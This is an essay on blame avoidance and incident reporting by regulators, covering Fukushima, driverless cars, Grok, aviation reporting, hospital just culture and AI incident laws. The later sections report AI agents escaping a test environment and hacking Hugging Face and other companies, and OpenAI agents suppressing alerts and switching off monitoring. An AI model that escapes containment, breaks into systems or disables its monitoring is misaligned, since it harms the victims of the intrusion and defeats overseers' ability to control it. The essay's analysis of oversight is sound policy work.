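Before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator was lenient about tsunami defences, which would cost money immediately but might never be needed. A parliamentary inquiry later called the accident man-made and criticised the regulator's closeness to the electricity companies.

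By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors had stopped, without any official having to order a national shutdown. Reactors regularly close for inspection, and after the Fukushima accident politicians and local governors held back from approving restarts. A new regulator began work that September and introduced stricter standards in 2013. When it found in 2014 that a plant at Sendai met them, its chairman declined to say that the plant was safe, while the government said it would rely on the regulator's judgement. If an accident followed, each could blame the other. But the chairman's distinction between meeting the standards and being safe was also reasonable, since no reactor is free of risk.

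While the reactors stayed closed, fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it, including for heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that this increased deaths in very cold weather. It estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, and concluded that the price rises had killed more people than the accident itself. Hardly any of the bereaved could have known that the closures had contributed to the death.

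The comparison with the accident is open to several objections. Japan has officially attributed only one death to radiation, so the accident's toll depends almost entirely on how many deaths one attributes to the evacuation. The study used 1,232. Fukushima prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths related to the disaster, though the earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of them. The study's estimate of deaths from higher prices covered only 21 cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, higher prices caused about 4,600 deaths nationally. A later abstract, for *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, keeps the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison.

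Even if the comparison is right, the shutdown may not have been a mistake. The people who died in the accident would have died whether or not other reactors stayed open, so the deaths caused by the shutdown should be compared with those that further accidents might have caused. In 2011 nobody knew how likely those accidents were. The government could also have subsidised heating for poor and elderly people while the reactors were closed. On the other hand, a full count of deaths from the shutdown would include those caused by air pollution from the extra fossil fuel.

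Fear of blame probably made Japanese officials slower to restart reactors, but the delays had other causes too. Many people opposed restarts, courts blocked some of them, and the plants needed better protection from tsunamis. An elected governor who follows voters' wishes may be avoiding blame or representing those voters.

### Driverless cars

Two California agencies regulate driverless taxis, and in 2023 one let Cruise expand shortly before the other restricted it. In August the utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers around the clock in San Francisco, despite objections from city officials. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet. In October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit over the dragging accident and the video it said Cruise had withheld.

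The DMV could blame Cruise's conduct rather than its own earlier approval, so the suspension may have protected the agency as well as the public. But the DMV's rules allowed it to suspend a permit for misrepresentation or an unreasonable safety risk, and it left Waymo's cars on the road. An agency that cared only about avoiding blame for the next accident would have had reason to stop both companies.

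American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, usually acts only after a defect appears, and the public can't accuse it of having approved a dangerous car. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports made the dangers easier to see and gave critics evidence to use against the agency if it did nothing. Claims Journal reported that by July 2026 federal officials were preparing safety rules to address mishaps involving driverless cars.

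### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early January 2026, news spread that people were using Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken steps to stop Grok making intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

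The investigation moved much more slowly after that. In February Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). By 14 October it had still not issued a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says the regulator found that some accounts with unverified ages could see pornography in certain circumstances. X fixed the problem immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties to protect children for the time being, without making any finding on them. If a regulator stops pursuing a company because it fixes a fault, the company has a reason to fix faults quickly but little reason to look for them before the regulator does.

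A regulator worried about blame might well open a case quickly and finish it slowly. Opening a case shows the public that the agency is acting, while a wrong decision could lead to a humiliating defeat in court. But Ofcom must by law give X a chance to respond before deciding, and other regulators are also slow. The European Commission took almost two years to fine X €120 million in an earlier case (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

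The law also limits which company Ofcom can investigate. People could make the same kind of image with the separate Grok app from xAI, the company behind the chatbot. In February Ofcom (2026) said that Britain's Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. It said it therefore couldn't investigate the app's creation of illegal images, and that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. This moved responsibility elsewhere, but it also appears to describe the Act accurately. Ofcom would have had more freedom to choose whether to investigate if the Act had clearly covered the app.

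Regulators risked criticism whether or not they acted. *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) noted that the European case risked criticism from the White House. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported growing political pressure in Britain for a tougher line on online safety. Doing nothing was probably riskier for both regulators, because the images had identifiable victims and received wide publicity.

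In October Ofcom asked for stronger powers. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggests letting the regulator order a company to act in urgent cases before an investigation ends. The letter also explains why fines alone may not work. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, but only two had paid, for a total of £135,000. Most of those fined were small services based abroad, so these figures are weak evidence of whether X would pay.

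A regulator can ask for more powers as a way to blame Parliament for a slow investigation. But if it gets those powers, it can't use that excuse next time. Ofcom's request is therefore some evidence that it wanted to be more effective, especially since it asked for specific changes to the law.

### Voluntary agreements and private certifiers

Governments can also rely on promises from companies. In May 2026 Ofcom accepted commitments from X about illegal hate and terrorist content. A regulator can obtain such a promise without proving that anyone broke the law, and if the company breaks its promise, people will direct much of their anger at the company. The public benefits if the company does something the regulator could not have forced it to do quickly, but is worse off if the promise replaces an investigation that would have achieved more.

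A private certifier would put another organisation between the government and a failure. According to Claims Journal, the US government was considering in July 2026 a watchdog for the most advanced AI models that would resemble Finra, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. A specialised body could pay more than the government and hire people who understand the models, but it could also come to depend on the companies it checks.

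The FAA's experience suggests that delegation does not reliably protect a regulator from blame. Boeing employees had certified the flight control computer, but inquiries into the MAX still blamed the FAA for supervising them badly. Before the crashes, delegation had made approvals cheaper and pleased Congress and the industry. An official who expects to leave before anything goes wrong may care more about those benefits than about a later inquiry. A government that appoints a private AI certifier would need enough expert staff to check the certifier's work, or it would learn of poor inspections only after an accident.

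### Do advisers without powers escape blame?

An agency that can only advise has an obvious defence against blame if others ignore its advice. The transport department's inspector general can audit the FAA but can't ground an aircraft. In 2015 it warned that the FAA had no adequate way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work. After the MAX crashes, that warning became evidence against the FAA, and Congress asked the inspector general for further investigations.

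Advisers who don't pay for the precautions they recommend have reason to warn often. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit, and the FAA agreed to all of them. But advisers also want to be taken seriously, so they have some reason to avoid warnings that prove foolish. They can also criticise a powerful agency more freely than its own managers can.

Advisers take a risk when they reassure the public. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassuring statements made before an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later and reduced the official's sentence. In Japan, the government abolished an advisory nuclear safety commission in 2012, along with the regulator it had advised. Lack of power didn't protect either group once people believed they had failed to warn of a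 disaster.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models that developers agree to share, but it has no legal power to stop a release. If a model later caused a disaster, the institute could point to that lack of power, unless it had called the model safe. It therefore has reason to publish narrow test results and leave others to decide what they mean for a release. It also has some reason to soften its criticism because, like private evaluators, it relies on developers' goodwill. These are predictions based on the institute's incentives, and it could disprove them by publishing clear judgements that embarrass developers.

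Giving such a body the power to block releases would make it answerable for disasters, but would also tempt it to delay, as drug regulators are tempted to. It might hold back a model that could help doctors find new treatments, and no patient would know what they had missed. Legislators could reduce this bias by requiring the agency to estimate what the public would lose from each delay and publish the estimate with its decision.

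### Fear of blame or something else?

Many regulatory decisions that look defensive have simpler causes. Ofcom's decision on the separate Grok app followed from the wording of the law. The FAA's Seattle office had too few people to check everything Boeing did. Politicians who want less regulation may appoint officials who share that view, and those officials would be lenient even if they expected no blame.

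A regulator's mistakes can also depend on the companies it regulates. Carpenter and Ting model a regulator that knows less about a product than the firm that makes it. Larger firms can afford more tests, and this affects both which products they submit and how the regulator interprets those submissions. When the testing period is short, the model predicts more mistaken approvals of large firms' products and more mistaken rejections of small firms' products. The pattern reverses when the testing period is long. These errors could look like timidity or favouritism even if the regulator had no fear of blame.

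Learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because an agency often learns about a danger from the same disaster it is blamed for. Researchers could look at products that the disaster revealed nothing about. If the FDA became slower after Vioxx only when reviewing similar painkillers, it was probably responding to what it had learned about them. If it became equally slow with unrelated drugs, such as antibiotics, fear of blame would be a more plausible explanation, though the FDA might also have discovered a weakness in how it reviewed every drug. For AI, researchers could compare how long an agency takes to review two models of similar measured danger, when only one comes from a company that has just been in the news for an accident.

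## Can accountability be arranged so that people report and fix mistakes?

Regulators often learn about a failure only from people who could be blamed for it. If the nurse in the sepsis case fears for her licence, she may not admit that she accepted the tool's ranking without checking it. The hospital then won't learn that its nurses have no time to check, and the next patient on heart drugs will face the same risk. But if the hospital promised never to punish anyone, it couldn't discipline a nurse who knowingly ignored a dying patient.

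### Error, risk-taking and recklessness

In a just culture, staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, but managers still punish recklessness. The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Many hospitals use a version by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, which sorts conduct into three kinds.

| Conduct | In the sepsis case | Employer's response |
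|---|---|---|
| Error | The nurse tries to move the patient up the list and clicks on the wrong name | Console her and redesign the screen |
| Risk-taking | She has stopped checking rankings because everyone has, and nothing has gone wrong so far | Coach her, and give nurses time to check |
| Recklessness | She sees that the woman is collapsing and leaves her waiting because her shift is about to end | Discipline her |

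The category depends on what the nurse knew and chose to do, not on how much harm followed. A wrong click that kills someone gets the same response as one a colleague notices in time. Reason also recommends a substitution test, which is to consider whether others with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If they would, replacing the nurse won't protect later patients from the same mistake.

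The line between risk-taking and recklessness is the hardest to draw, because both involve breaking the rules. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that it matters most who draws the line. For example, a manager who cut the number of nurses has an obvious interest in calling a nurse's shortcut reckless.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

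On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same misjudgement and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

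1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read it. If it describes a crime or an accident, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise they may phone the reporter for details. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back, so that NASA no longer has the name.
4. They remove or blur dates, airlines and anything else that could identify the reporter, and add the report to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them.
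5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still open a case. It can't use the report as evidence, and the reporter can produce the strip to avoid a fine or suspension.

The protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The violation also can't have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the person was unfit to fly, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can put the violation on their record.

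A promise to protect people who report mistakes is more believable when the body collecting the reports can't punish them. NASA, for example, collects reports for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but has no power to punish pilots. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports at all if the reports could make it look bad. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also involved the industry early in designing ASRS, which had received more than two million reports by 2023.

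That total shows that people use the system, but not how many crashes the reports prevented. Flying also became safer because of better engines, training and collision warnings. Some pilots file a report mainly for the protection, so the number of reports about a hazard is a poor guide to how common it is.

Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection increases reporting. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment. Controllers who failed to report could be punished. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number of such incidents probably did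 not triple, so most must have gone unreported before.

American railways copied ASRS with much less success. NASA collects the reports there too, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. An independent collector therefore isn't enough if companies can stay out.

### Do better hospitals report more mistakes?

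Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared survey answers from eight units in two hospitals with the drug errors that researchers detected there. The units that rated their nurse managers and teamwork more highly had higher error rates, although Edmondson had expected better-run teams to make fewer errors. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days.

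Edmondson suspected that good leadership made staff more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant interviewed staff and ranked the units by openness without knowing their error rates or survey results. The ranking closely matched the error rates. Eight units are too few to confirm the explanation, and the study couldn't count errors that nobody detected. But it shows why a regulator shouldn't simply punish the hospital, or the AI developer, that reports the most incidents.

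A larger study suggests that the number of incident reports from a hospital is a poor measure of its safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) examined 5.9 million reports from English hospitals and found that hospitals that reported more incidents did not have significantly higher or lower death rates. Reporting was more common where staff believed that reports were confidential and where they heard what had been done in response. Collecting reports without acting on them takes up staff time and does not make patients safer.

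### Telling patients what went wrong

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting mistakes to patients and offering compensation when poor care had injured them, without waiting for a lawsuit. They still fought claims when they believed the care had been reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) covers claims from 1995 to 2007.

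| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Monthly liability costs also fell by about 59%. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. It measured only claims and costs, so it doesn't show whether fewer patients were injured.

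Later results were mixed. At a hospital in Chicago, Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that a similar programme nearly doubled the number of incident reports and halved the number of claims. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had programmes with others that had none. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at only some of the four, but none did worse, and the programmes had no significant effect on other outcomes. The Massachusetts study is the best evidence of the three because it had a comparison group, and it supports the modest conclusion that hospitals can admit mistakes without a large increase in lawsuits.

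Keeping an admission of a mistake out of court may not prevent lawsuits if the injured person isn't offered compensation. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't perform surgery. An apology may have alerted patients to a mistake they would otherwise have missed, and suing may have been their only way to get compensation.

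Michigan also had an advantage that AI companies lack. The university employed the doctors, ran the hospitals and insured both, so one organisation could admit a mistake and pay for it. If the triage tool kills a patient, the hospital, the tool's maker and the model's developer have separate lawyers and insurers, and whichever apologises first may end up paying the others' share.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

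In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, was supposed to give a patient, Charlene Murphey, a sedative called Versed. Vaught couldn't find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, so she used an override, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died. Vaught admitted her mistake as soon as she learned of it.

The hospital dismissed Vaught and settled with the family on confidential terms. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators as it should have, and they learned of it from an anonymous tip. In 2019 prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide but did not charge the hospital. They argued that she had ignored a series of warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Her lawyer said nurses at Vanderbilt routinely used the override because of problems with the cabinets. In just-culture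 terms, the two sides disagreed about whether she had been reckless or had taken a risk that her workplace treated as normal. In March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught's own account helped convict her, which gave nurses a reason to fear being honest about their mistakes. The American Nurses Association warned that nurses would report fewer errors. This prediction is hard to check because nobody can count unreported errors. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from prosecution for most mistakes in care, but not for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

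Murphey's family might fairly ask what they would still be entitled to under such protections. A 2005 federal law keeps out of court many of the safety analyses that American hospitals prepare for outside safety organisations. An injured patient's family can get the medical records but may never see the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong. Protection from blame can also keep a manager in a job they should lose. Michigan's programme avoided much of the secrecy about mistakes by explaining them to patients directly, and ASRS limits who escapes punishment by excluding accidents, crimes and repeat offenders from its protection.

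### What the AI laws require

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries. They describe a reporting system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident counts, how close an incident must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal shapes most of the other features. A system meant for learning needs people to volunteer information about minor events, while one meant for accountability needs names and the power to punish. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

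The new AI laws lean towards accountability. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights. The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review.

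New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

The European Union has two sets of rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Article 73 of its AI Act applies to makers of "high-risk" systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. Makers of the most powerful general models have a separate duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

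| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU code, general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by a model | Death, injury or catastrophe | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, disrupted infrastructure | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as stolen weights |
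| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the financial regulator | National authority | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Near misses | Only the deception category | Mostly excluded | Excluded | Only as background to a serious incident |
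| Public access | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Authorities must protect confidential information | Same |

None of these rules gives a company protection like that which ASRS gives a pilot. An exemption from public-records law stops a journalist from requesting a report, but it doesn't stop a judge from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. The statute's reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general, who also enforces the law, pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. New York divides the work a little more clearly. The new office will oversee the reports, and the attorney general has created a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines there can reach $3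 million for repeat offences (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

European companies may also have to disclose more in court under a new product liability directive. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets judges order a company to disclose relevant evidence.

It is too early to judge how well any of these systems work. California's Cal OES runs a portal where developers and the public can file confidential reports, but the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so the public doesn't know how many reports have arrived. New York's duty hasn't started. In Europe, the duty on general models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their makers until a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as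 late as December 2027 for most uses. The best-known allegation under SB 53 since the summer concerns a different duty. The Midas Project, which had also challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because the break-in caused no known death or injury, the law treated it much as aviation once treated United's near miss with the mountain.

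Other industries learn a great deal from incidents that cause little or no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that covered only major harm would miss more than 99% of them.

Companies publicly disclosed several of the hacks, though the law didn't require them to. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic described similar behaviour by its models, and Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company (SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026)). Some of the victims already knew, so the companies may have expected the news to come out.

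On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without proper safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited the company's own publications. In October OpenAI had revealed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

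A rival's lawyer could read the suit as a warning to publish less, but Bonta also accuses OpenAI of concealment. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the suit penalises withholding information as well as publishing it. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and is cooperating with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

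The company also objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This resembles Reason's substitution test, since it implies that others in OpenAI's position would have had the same accident. The test works well for nurses, because there are millions of them and most are careful, but badly for a handful of competing companies that may all be taking the same unreasonable risk. Bonta alleges in his complaint that the attack was instead "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If so, the company's conduct was close to recklessness, which can be punished even in a just culture.

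Two days after Bonta sued, the governor's office proposed expanding incident reporting, requiring outside testing, and creating a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The legislature would have to turn many of these recommendations into law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53, also says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

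### Lawyers and engineers

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms, because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. He hoped that companies and governments would add their own records. McGregor (2026) concludes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years they mostly have not done so.

McGregor blames a conflict between a company's engineers and its lawyers. The engineers need a detailed, honest account of what went wrong and why. The lawyers see the same account as a written admission that the company's product hurt someone, and a plaintiff could demand a copy. He thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies therefore collect what he calls "incident analogues", such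 as bug reports and user complaints, which record some of the same facts without mentioning harm.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. In the sepsis case, a lawyer might read the nurse's report and tell the engineers only that the tool must handle patients on heart drugs correctly. The engineers could then fix the fault without writing a document about the death.

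This arrangement might get more faults fixed, but it lets lawyers control what engineers learn. Former Meta researchers complained of this kind of control, saying lawyers had restricted their questions. An engineer who doesn't know how the patient died may also fix the wrong thing. The patient's family gets nothing from the arrangement, whereas Michigan's hospitals both fixed mistakes and explained them.

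McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have collected reports of software flaws for decades, and companies don't see this as gathering evidence for plaintiffs. He points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, which would define the kinds of AI incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security would leave out many of the harms in this field, such as a wrong ranking in an emergency department or a conversation with a suicidal teenager, which involve no breach of security.

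### What could work for a few rich rivals?

Wei and Heim doubt that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would suit AI developers. Strong airline unions helped to run some of the FAA's other reporting schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI developers also compete fiercely and guard technical details that others would need in order to learn from an incident, and their products cause harm in many industries at once.

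Anonymity would be especially hard to preserve. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing a name and a date, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots. Only about a dozen companies train the most advanced AI models. If an anonymised report said that a model had escaped from its test environment and broken into a platform for sharing AI models, readers would know which company it was about. California's yearly summary will therefore have to be vague or risk revealing which company it describes. Officials could instead share details privately with people who can use them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators, but it would not get the details to engineers at rival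 companies, who need them most.

Pilots also have a personal reason to want other pilots to learn from their mistakes, since they all fly in the same airspace. It is unclear whether AI developers have a similar incentive, because a developer may gain customers when a rival's model fails but may also lose them if the failure frightens the public away from AI in general.

Protection for individuals seems easier to copy. An engineer who notices that a model has disabled its own monitoring could report it to a body with no power over her or her employer, and keep her job even if she had set up the monitoring badly. The company would remain liable for any harm. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger, but most near misses are much less serious. Because the teams are small, the employer might guess who made the report, so the law would need to punish retaliation as well as conceal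 the engineer's name.

For companies, the Danish approach of requiring reports and protecting those who make them looks more promising than a voluntary scheme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near miss would cost a developer $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became public, that a hidden near miss has a 10% chance of becoming public, and that the developer would then also be fined $1 million for hiding it. Hiding the near miss costs $300,000 on average, which is 10% of $3 million. If reports are made public, reporting costs $2 million, and the fine would have to exceed $18 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding. But if the law kept reports confidential and out of court, so that reporting cost only $200,000, the $1 million fine would be enough.

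The protection should cover the report and leave the underlying facts open to a court, as it does for pilots. A family could then still demand the triage tool's records and question its engineers, though it couldn't read the company's report to the reporting body. This puts victims at a disadvantage, more so with AI than with aviation because outsiders find it so hard to work out why a model failed. Lawmakers could reduce that disadvantage by limiting the protection to near misses. Once someone has been hurt, the company would have to explain to both the victim and the state what happened.

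Even a protected duty to report fails if companies can argue about what it covers. Wei and Heim describe a study of American state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. An AI law could avoid some of these arguments by listing events that engineers can recognise, such as a model entering a computer system without permission or switching off its own monitoring. Developers were reportedly investigating thousands of such events after the July hack, so the body that collected the reports would need enough technical staff to pick out the few that matter.

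Those staff would be hard to find outside the companies. One *Trust but Verify* author has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers now works at OpenAI. Such moves give the office expertise it badly needs, but they also mean that a developer deciding whether to admit a mistake may know the person who will read the incident report, and may one day employ them.
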